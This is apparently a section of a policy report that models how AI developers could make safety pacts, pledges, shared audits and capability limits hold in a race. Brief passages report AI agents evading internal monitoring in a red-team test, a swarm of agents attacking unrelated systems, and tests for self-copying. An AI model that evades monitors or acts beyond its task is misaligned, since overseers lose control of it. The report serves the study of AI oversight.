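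The players were students who made one decision for small sums, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI companies, but the reasoning carries over. Nobody knows how much safety work would prevent an AI disaster, and the running example has no cliff, since each payer adds 3.33 percentage points to the chance of avoiding one. Developers therefore should not expect fear of disaster to enforce their pact. They also should not rely much on pledges, because most students broke theirs when the threshold was very uncertain. But developers can write a sharp, known threshold into the agreement itself, such as a minimum participation clause. Barrett and Dannenberg point to treaties that changed the incentives in another way, such as the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

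### Rivals outside the pact

A Chinese developer that refuses to join a pact among American companies is less of a problem than a holdout as strong as the members would be, because it starts from behind. Each delay the members share reduces their lead over it, so they can accept a safety measure if the total delay stays well within that lead.

Suppose an outsider, D, is six months behind A, B and C, and capability doubles every six months. D keeps its own pace and has no safety costs. The table shows D's chance of winning, calculated with the contest formula, after the three members all delay by the same amount.

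| Delay shared by the members | D's chance at m = 5 | D's chance at m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | Under 0.01% |
| 13 days (the safeguard) | 1.3% | Under 0.01% |
| 3 months | 5.6% | 0.03% |
| 6 months | 25% | 25% |
| 12 months | 91% | Over 99.9% |

The safeguard uses about 7 percent of the six-month lead and hardly changes D's chance. A 12-month slowdown uses twice the lead and makes D the favorite. In a very decisive race, the members can use half of the lead at almost no risk, but they lose nearly everything if they use much more than all of it. They therefore need a reliable estimate of the lead, with a margin for error.

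Modest costs also add up. Ten safeguards that each took 5 percent of the remaining compute would together take 40 percent and delay the members by about 4.4 months, which is most of D's distance. Members who keep adding safeguards should track the total compute used, even if each safeguard uses little.

The budget is smaller than it looks if D can steal the members' models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take model weights or copy algorithmic secrets overnight. But a follower that depends on copying the leaders will also slow down when they do. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that moves more slowly than the follower's own research loses its place unless it finishes first.

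Parrack argues that the budget can also refill. By his figures, the United States is a few months ahead of China in research but has about nine times as much AI compute. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two are equally capable. The American lab could then match its rival's speed with less than 30 percent of its own compute. That would leave more than 70 percent for safety, security and customers, far more than a safeguard that takes 5 percent would need.

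Safety failures also use up the budget. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026. If A's safeguard prevented even one such setback, it could save more than the 13 days it takes. However, his argument depends on the compute advantage lasting, and he considers three objections: China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

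### How far domestic rules can go

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much delay safety requires, and so about whether a lead of this size is enough. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. He proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate first and then that there be an attempt to coordinate with China. In November, he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

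Lifland reads the November essay as implying that domestic rules can probably achieve this, although Amodei does not say so outright. Lifland disagrees. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them, so he thinks a slowdown would have to last many years and probably include China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

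The budget is tight even for Amodei's more modest target. By his own estimate, an extra year would use up the whole lead over Chinese models, and two years would require something more. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, which could slow China and so enlarge the budget, but may also make an agreement harder to reach. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Chinese government attacked the September essay within days.

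The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, which these calculations cannot settle. If alignment needs only a year or two of extra work, American companies might manage most of the delay themselves, with help from a compute advantage and good security. A domestic pact cannot provide enough time if alignment needs many years.

A's safeguard doesn't depend on who is right. It delays A's members once, by about 13 days, while a slowdown uses up more of the lead every month it continues. American developers can therefore agree on a modest safeguard without waiting for a treaty with China, as long as they keep enough of their lead for the other safety measures they may need.

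## Using voluntary and conditional commitments

The simplest way for American developers to agree on A's safeguard is to promise to run it. Promises need no new law, and AI companies have made many since 2023. Like any other pact, a promise relies on coverage, penalties, detection and conditionality (whether each promise depends on the others).

### From a lone pledge to an audited one

A unilateral pledge covers one developer. If A promises to run the safeguard whatever B and C do, then at m = 5, with a prize of 300 units and the disaster risk from the running example, A's expected prize falls from 80 units to about 70, and running the safeguard takes away 1 more unit. Only A's reputation holds it to the promise, and outsiders know only what A publishes.

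In a parallel pledge, several developers make the same promise at about the same time, often at a government's invitation. This can bring in all three developers, the number a pact needs at m = 5. But no promise depends on another, so A still gains about 13 units by quietly switching off its safeguard, 12 from better odds and 1 from lower running costs.

A conditional pledge removes the gain from dropping a safeguard if rivals notice quickly. Developer A promises to run the safeguard only while developers B and C run theirs, and they promise the same, so a developer that stops will soon lose its advantage. B and C also need a way to check that A is running its safeguard. An outside audit can provide one if the auditor reports to the rivals or the public as well as to the company that hired it.

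| Form | Coverage | Penalty | Detection | Conditionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | One developer | Reputation | Whatever the developer publishes | None |
| Parallel pledge | Everyone who signs | Reputation | Whatever each developer publishes | None |
| Conditional pledge | The named rivals, if they accept | Rivals stop too | None of its own | Yes |
| Pledge with outside audit | Everyone who accepts the audit | Reputation, plus anything the contract adds | The auditor's reports, if rivals see them | Only if the parties write it in |

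### When a voluntary agreement beats a general rule

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues extended the racing model from *To regulate or not*. Before the race, developers may sign a binding agreement to act safely or decline to sign. The other party or an institution punishes a developer that signs and then acts unsafely, but nobody punishes one that never signed. The researchers compared this with punishing all unsafe conduct, which sometimes forced developers to be careful where speed was worth the risk. The voluntary agreement led to the better outcome throughout the short races they studied.

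The earlier formulas show why. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If the risk of a setback is 20 percent, two unsafe developers each earn 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much as each of two safe ones. A ban on unsafe conduct would cost them a sixth of their earnings, so they would not sign it voluntarily. If the risk is 50 percent, unsafe developers earn only 0.75 times as much, and both gain by signing.

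The cost of arranging the agreement limits when developers will sign it. At a 50 percent risk, signing is worthwhile if the arrangement costs each developer less than 25 percent of what it would earn by acting safely. At lower risks, developers gain less by signing. If the arrangement costs 5 percent of safe earnings, they will sign only when the risk is above about 37 percent, although safety is better for them from 33 percent.

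The punishment must also be large enough to deter cheating. At a 50 percent risk, a developer that breaks its commitment while its partner complies expects the equivalent of 75 percent of the prize, compared with 50 percent if it also complies, so the punishment must take more than a third of its winnings. The agreement should bind neither developer until both have signed, as in an assurance contract.

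The same two tests apply to A's safeguard at m = 5. Each developer expects 89 units if all three run it and 80 if none does, so an agreement is worth making if it costs each of them less than 9 units to negotiate and administer. The expected punishment for breaking it must be more than 13 units.

The case for voluntary agreements is weaker when the public bears much of the harm. Developers decide whether to sign based on their own earnings, so they may decline an agreement that everyone else would want them to sign. In that case, a general rule is better. The model also assumes that someone reliably punishes developers who break an agreement, but the public pledges AI companies have made so far mostly lack such enforcement.

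### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted commitments at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) preserves the text. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on models' limits. Nine more companies joined over the following year. President Biden called the commitments "a promising step" and added that managing the risk would require new laws, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

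In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores probably understate what companies did, because a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how. But a rival has only the same public evidence when deciding whether to keep its own promise.

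At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to define what level of risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, by METR's count. xAI had only a draft at the deadline and finished its policy in August 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025, and noted that most risk management was still voluntary.

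A 60 percent rate is poor for a promise to publish a document. However, the 12 that published include all the leading American developers, which are the closest to each other in the race. Most of the other eight, such as IBM and Samsung, are not contenders for the lead. The Chinese signatories among the eight, including Zhipu, matter more.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five others signed an updated version in July 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They promised to assess models for safety before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to attack computer systems, but it did not publish the results. Neither the Chinese pledges nor the American ones depend on what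 the other side does.

Some governments have since made parts of these promises compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law. Zhang and colleagues see the European Union's code of practice and these state laws converging on the same approach. The laws greatly improve coverage, because a developer can no longer avoid the duty by not signing.

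The penalty is still small, at most $1 million per violation in California. For a company with Anthropic's estimated compute budget of nearly $40 billion a year, a safeguard that takes 5 percent of compute costs about $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum fine. Each developer also writes its own framework, so it can lower its standard and still comply. But it must publish any changes to the framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. At m = 5 or even m = 20, that is soon enough for rivals to respond to an announced change, though not to a secret one.

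### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

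Each company agreed to four layers of control: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text of the agreement had no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

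| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

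The accord has good coverage for a domestic pledge, since it includes all the leading American developers. But as Gan points out, it sets no penalties, does not limit the speed of development and does not require companies to publish audit results. If A's auditor found that A had switched off its safeguard, B and C might never hear of it. Each company also remains bound if another ignores its duty.

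The dates make the first steps easier to check, because reporters can ask each company on January 1 whether it has hired an auditor. After that, checking becomes harder. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also say only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company could miss that date without breaking its word.

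The companies could strengthen the accord without a new law. If they used their regular meetings to agree on one minimum control, and told their auditors to report to all six whether each company was running it, the control would cover all six and they could detect violations. A's safeguard, which monitors AI agents, would be a suitable control. The White House statement already includes a request for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

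### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take rivals' conduct into account, usually as a reason to do less. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

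Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar clause, which allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without them. Anthropic would then say how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The company's first policy, in 2023, had also promised to pause training if its safety measures were not ready. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause alone and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

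According to *Time*, the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Restraint under these conditions would set the company back least. In the running example, a developer three months ahead in a very decisive race loses almost nothing by accepting a 5 percent safety cost alone. But American developers are so close together that Anthropic may seldom be sure it leads, and Anthropic itself makes that judgment.

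In principle, a clause that relaxes a safeguard when rivals drop theirs supplies the threat that a conditional pledge needs. OpenAI's threat is weak because the word "may" leaves rivals unsure how it would respond. The clause also applies to any frontier developer, so the least careful one can trigger it. If each of five other developers has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing an unprotected system in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. If every developer has such a clause, each can cite the last one that relaxed its safeguards, and all of them may end up only slightly more careful than the worst.

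These clauses have a reasonable justification for catastrophic risks. Once one developer has released a dangerous capability without protection, the same protection on everyone else's models prevents much less harm. This argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. A filter against weapons advice loses much of its value once a rival's unfiltered model gives the same advice, but a developer that monitors its own AI agents still prevents accidents within its own operations.

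### Anthropic's offer to pause

A conditional promise can also lead developers to do more. In a June 2026 Anthropic Institute essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, described this as a market leader publicly stating that it was prepared to stop developing its most lucrative products.

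The statement is unusual, but "we expect" is a forecast rather than a promise, and Anthropic could truthfully say later that its expectations had changed. The condition is also demanding. Anthropic wants a meaningful pause to include several well-resourced developers in more than one country, all stopping under the same conditions and each able to verify that the others have stopped. It argues that if it paused first and alone, this would only change who leads, and that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

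These reasons are much weaker for a modest safeguard. Running A's safeguard alone would set Anthropic back by about 13 days, so careless rivals could gain little ground, and a first agreement would not need to include China. Anthropic and its American rivals could therefore make the same kind of offer about one safeguard, with a condition that is much easier to meet.

Such an offer also carries less legal risk than a pause, which Felstead thinks a court might treat as an illegal agreement to restrict output. But it still carries some risk, since AI users have already sued four developers for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

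### Whether promises survive when they become costly

Critics expect companies to abandon voluntary commitments once keeping them becomes burdensome. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and judged developers' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design. Gan's model suggests that labs might also abandon pledges to slow down, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

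A natural reply is that promises are easier to keep when safety costs are small. In the running example at m = 5, A gains about 13 units, including the running cost it saves, by skipping a 5 percent safeguard while the others run theirs. If the safeguard took 25 percent of compute, cost five times as much to run and prevented the same amount of harm, A would gain about 91 units by skipping it. Making the safeguard five times as costly thus makes the gain from skipping it seven times as large. A might plausibly lose 13 units, or 14 percent of what it expects to win, through damage to its reputation. To deter A from skipping the larger safeguard, bad publicity would have to take away more than everything A expects to win, which is hard to imagine.

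Calls and promises to make large sacrifices have failed, as the critics expect. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but, as Felstead notes, no lab paused. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone before it had to keep it. However, the company later delayed a training run by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so a developer sometimes makes a sacrifice it has not promised.

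Some evidence also supports the reply. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic was one of them, and it had committed to doing this in its policy. First-generation misuse classifiers, the sort of safeguard involved, had a modest cost. These companies also had reason to fear lawsuits and scandal, so we can't tell how much their promises contributed.

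But companies have also broken promises that would have cost little to keep. In 2023, Google promised to report on significant new models. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety documentation until about three weeks later. Writing the report earlier would have cost almost nothing compared with developing the model. Google defended the delay by saying the release was experimental. The 2023 text did not clearly allow or forbid an exception for experimental releases.

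OpenAI's promise of compute is the closest precedent for A's safeguard. In July 2023, the company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research never received that share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Because the pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023, it would have been a shrinking share of OpenAI's fast-growing supply. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge until employees talked to a reporter, about ten months after it was made.

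The record therefore only partly supports the reply. Low cost seems to help, but developers have kept modest promises mainly when outsiders could see the result, as they can with a published framework or a filter that refuses dangerous requests. A's safeguard runs inside the company, where outsiders can't easily see it. OpenAI's compute pledge also concerned internal work, and it failed. This conclusion is tentative because there are few cases and companies choose what to promise, but it suggests working on ways to prove compliance before asking for larger penalties.

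### Wording a promise that rivals can rely on

Suppose A, B and C each sign this invented commitment: "From March 1, we will monitor all our internal AI agents for as long as the other two signatories do the same. If the auditor reports that either has stopped for more than seven days, we may suspend our monitoring for up to six weeks." Whether such a promise would work depends on the trigger, the response, the named parties, the proof and the expiry date. Anthropic raises several of the same questions about a pause, which it says must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

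The trigger should be a fact that an outsider can check. "Stopped for more than seven days" is easier to verify than "without comparable safeguards", because the parties could disagree about what is comparable. The seven-day threshold also keeps a brief technical failure from ending the pact. The response should be equally definite. A six-week suspension of the safeguard is about long enough to deter cheating at m = 5 if rivals discover it within a month, and the safeguard then resumes without a new negotiation.

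Signatories can name the companies whose actions would release them from their commitments, so that a distant or reckless company can't do so. A clause that refers only to "another developer" makes every safeguard depend on the least careful company in the world. The list should include every rival close enough to threaten the signatories' positions. They could add a newcomer once it comes within, say, three months of the leader.

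Each signatory needs evidence that the others are running the safeguard. The auditor could publish a one-line monthly statement for each company confirming whether the safeguard is running. A statement that the company has "appropriate controls" would be much less useful, because it could still be true after the company switched the safeguard off.

A fixed expiry date is risky for the same reason as a known end to the race. If rivals take a month to discover a breach, then at m = 5 a developer gains by cheating once the pact has a little over two months left, and the pact may unravel much earlier. The 2023 White House commitments had no fixed end date, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. A, B and C could use the same rule and let any of them leave by public notice, which would release the other two at once. They should still review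 the method every year or so, because a promise to use the first misuse classifiers, for example, would have kept its signatories paying for them after far cheaper ones appeared.

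## Sharing evaluations and auditors

Outsiders can't easily tell whether developer A's agent-monitoring system is switched on, so A's promise to run it is hard to rely on. Developers B and C could find out through a shared evaluation, in which all three developers agree on one test and an outside auditor applies it to each of them.

### What a common test changes

A shared test shortens the detection lag. An auditor who checks monthly and reports within two weeks leaves rivals enough time to respond even at m = 20, where the longest tolerable lag is about three months.

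Sharing evaluations also holds every developer to the same standard. When each company writes its own test, company A can truthfully report that it passed while doing half as much monitoring as company B, which then bears a larger safety cost. The competitive losses from safety work cancel out only if the companies' costs are similar.

Sharing one test saves money compared with each developer building its own. This matters mainly to smaller developers, because the cost of an evaluation is negligible for the largest ones. The largest developers are probably shorter on specialists who can design a good test than on money.

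### Five things to agree on

The developers need to agree on which risk to test for, which test to use, what score counts as a pass, who runs the test and what happens if a model fails. They should do this before any results arrive, because afterwards each developer will know which rules favor its own model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Evaluators can test for this by asking novices to simulate the main steps, with and without the model, and measuring how much it helps.

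A's safeguard needs a different kind of test, one that checks whether the monitoring works. An evaluator could have agents imitate forbidden actions, such as copying model weights, and count how many the monitor catches. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that, in a stress test of this general kind, two researchers with deep access found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

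The pass mark should therefore set minimums for both how much the monitor covers and how much it detects. A, B and C might require that it cover every internal agent and detect 90 percent of the planted actions. The auditor who runs the test should report to all three.

Retesting developers who fail an inspection protects honest ones but weakens deterrence. The earlier inspection, which catches half of all cheats and wrongly accuses a tenth of honest developers, needs a penalty of about 30 units at m = 5, giving an honest developer an expected loss of 3 units. If the penalty applies only after a second, independent failure, the chance of catching a cheat falls to a quarter, so the penalty has to rise to about 50 units. Even with this higher penalty, an honest developer's expected loss falls to about half a unit.

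### Coordinated pausing

Felstead describes a more ambitious use of shared tests that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers are told, so they can stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to contain it. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers set in advance.

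The scheme has several versions. In the voluntary version, each developer, under public pressure, decides for itself whether to pause. In the contractual version, the developers sign an agreement with each other that obliges them to pause. In the shared-auditor version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers the voluntary version the least risky under antitrust law and the contractual version the most risky.

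The running example shows why a pause needs to be shared. Suppose A's model fails the test and A pauses for two months, capability otherwise doubles every six months, and pausing stops progress completely. At m = 5, A's chance of winning falls from 33 to 14 percent if it pauses alone. If B also pauses but C continues, saying its model is not similar enough to A's, A and B each have a 19 percent chance and C has 61 percent. If all three pause, each keeps its 33 percent chance. The definition of a "similar" model may therefore matter as much as the test.

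These figures overstate the loss, since research usually continues during a pause. But even a smaller loss might lead A to hide a failure under the voluntary version, because it can't be sure that anyone else will pause too. The contractual version gives A more assurance but needs a way to detect cheating. A shared auditor can provide both the assurance and the detection, although one mistaken result could then stop all three companies.

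Pauses also reduce the members' lead over outsiders. At m = 5, a shared two-month pause raises the chance of winning for D, the developer six months behind, from 1 to about 3 percent. The members could accept one such pause, but not a test that triggered several a year.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while only the developer is using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which evaluators can't examine by testing the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, cites the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.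 The problem arose much earlier in development than the final tests.

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 as the first step of his plan for pacing AI. They would have access similar to employees', check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.

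On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

By October 15, Anthropic had started giving a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, is also an evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

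Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of Altman's promise. For example, METR's first assessment covers misbehavior in one large training run, although METR sets its own priorities within that run.

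Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows what an evaluator can tell the public. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Rivals could treat a refusal as a warning, though it would be weaker evidence than a finding.

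The two programs make it possible to check a safeguard like A's, but they don't yet form a shared test. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated different terms, and neither program is designed to show rivals whether a particular safeguard is running. METR works with both companies, so it could apply the same monitoring test to each if they agreed. The White House Accord's auditors could extend the test to the other signatories. Amodei also wants a federal law requiring testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

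### Tests across companies and by governments

Developers have already let others test their models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The center could run the models on its own computers because DeepSeek publishes their weights. Members of a pact can therefore test an outsider's models if the outsider publishes the weights, but those tests won't show whether it monitors its internal agents.

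The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same test, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, according to *How good is Mythos?*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step in at least one of its ten attempts. Using the same test lets a government compare models fairly, but publishing the result also lets every rival see who is ahead.

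The closest thing to a shared audit so far is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 to assess whether AI agents could intentionally cause harm inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR gave each company a private report, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR released, according to the link aggregator backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The coverage is encouraging, since four of the five leading American developers took part, but participation was voluntary and there was no set penalty for a poor result.

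### When revealing capabilities calms a race

An evaluation can reveal how strong a developer is, as well as how careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness about strength reduces competition between rivals that are far apart and intensifies it between those that are nearly level, and that it does more harm than good only when the race is very decisive. In less decisive races, secrecy is worse because a weak competitor doesn't learn that it has almost no chance, so it keeps taking risks.

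In the running example, suppose a developer's safety measures together take a quarter of its compute. Dropping them would multiply its odds against a rival by about 4 at m = 5 and by about 315 at m = 20. In the plotted case, openness became harmful at a factor of about 400. The comparison is rough because that case has two competitors and a wider spread of capabilities than exists among today's leaders. The comparison suggests that openness is probably harmless in a commercial race but risky in a close race to a single breakthrough.

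The model also shows why developers need to know about one another's precautions. When carelessness by either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster, each relies on the other's safety work and does less itself, which makes the race more dangerous. In the running example, carelessness by any of the three developers can cause a disaster.

An auditor can report on precautions without revealing who is ahead. The table compares what B and C would learn about A's strength from four kinds of report.

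| What the auditor reports about A | What B and C learn about A's strength |
|---|---|
| The monitoring system ran all month | Almost nothing |
| An unreleased model failed a dangerous-capability test | A has reached at least that capability |
| The model's exact score | Roughly how far ahead or behind A is |
| Scores for each new model over time | A's position and its speed |

The first kind is enough for A's safeguard. The auditor should publish it on a fixed date each month, because a report timed to a new model would reveal that the model exists. Coordinated pausing needs the second kind, and leaving out the developer's name helps only a little, because if an auditor tells B that some developer has failed, B knows it must be A or C.

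METR's work shows that an evaluator can publish its conclusions without publishing all of the evidence. METR relied heavily on non-public information from Anthropic in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on it. For a 2025 review of another Anthropic report, METR asked the company to confirm key assumptions on a checklist, but could not publish the answers. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that redactions from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions, but that the evaluation was not meant to be a robust form of formal oversight. A shared audit would have to be stronger than that, because rivals would use the result to decide whether to keep a safeguard.

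### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a shared measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model gives each correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers usually report pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

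OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published several years of the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He also suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked AI companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can become, and to require proof that safeguards are adequate before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal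 a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

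Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. He would also track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

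Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming such a limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. The analysis also warns that developers could keep discovering better training methods and use them all at once when the limit ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome a limit on pretraining performance if a reasonable third party enforced it.

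Comparing companies is harder still because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models assign the same passage a total surprise of 300 bits, but one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 130, their perplexities are about 5.7 and 5.0. Measuring surprise per character would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test texts.

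The gap left by reinforcement learning is more serious. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models improve about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as the best open-weight models do overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

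Halving the speed of progress would be a large effect, so the measure could help pace AI if an auditor checked it and developers combined it with other limits. A's safeguard doesn't need it, because a low perplexity doesn't show that a company monitors its agents. Publishing the perplexity also reveals what a compliance report can keep private.

### How shared tests fail

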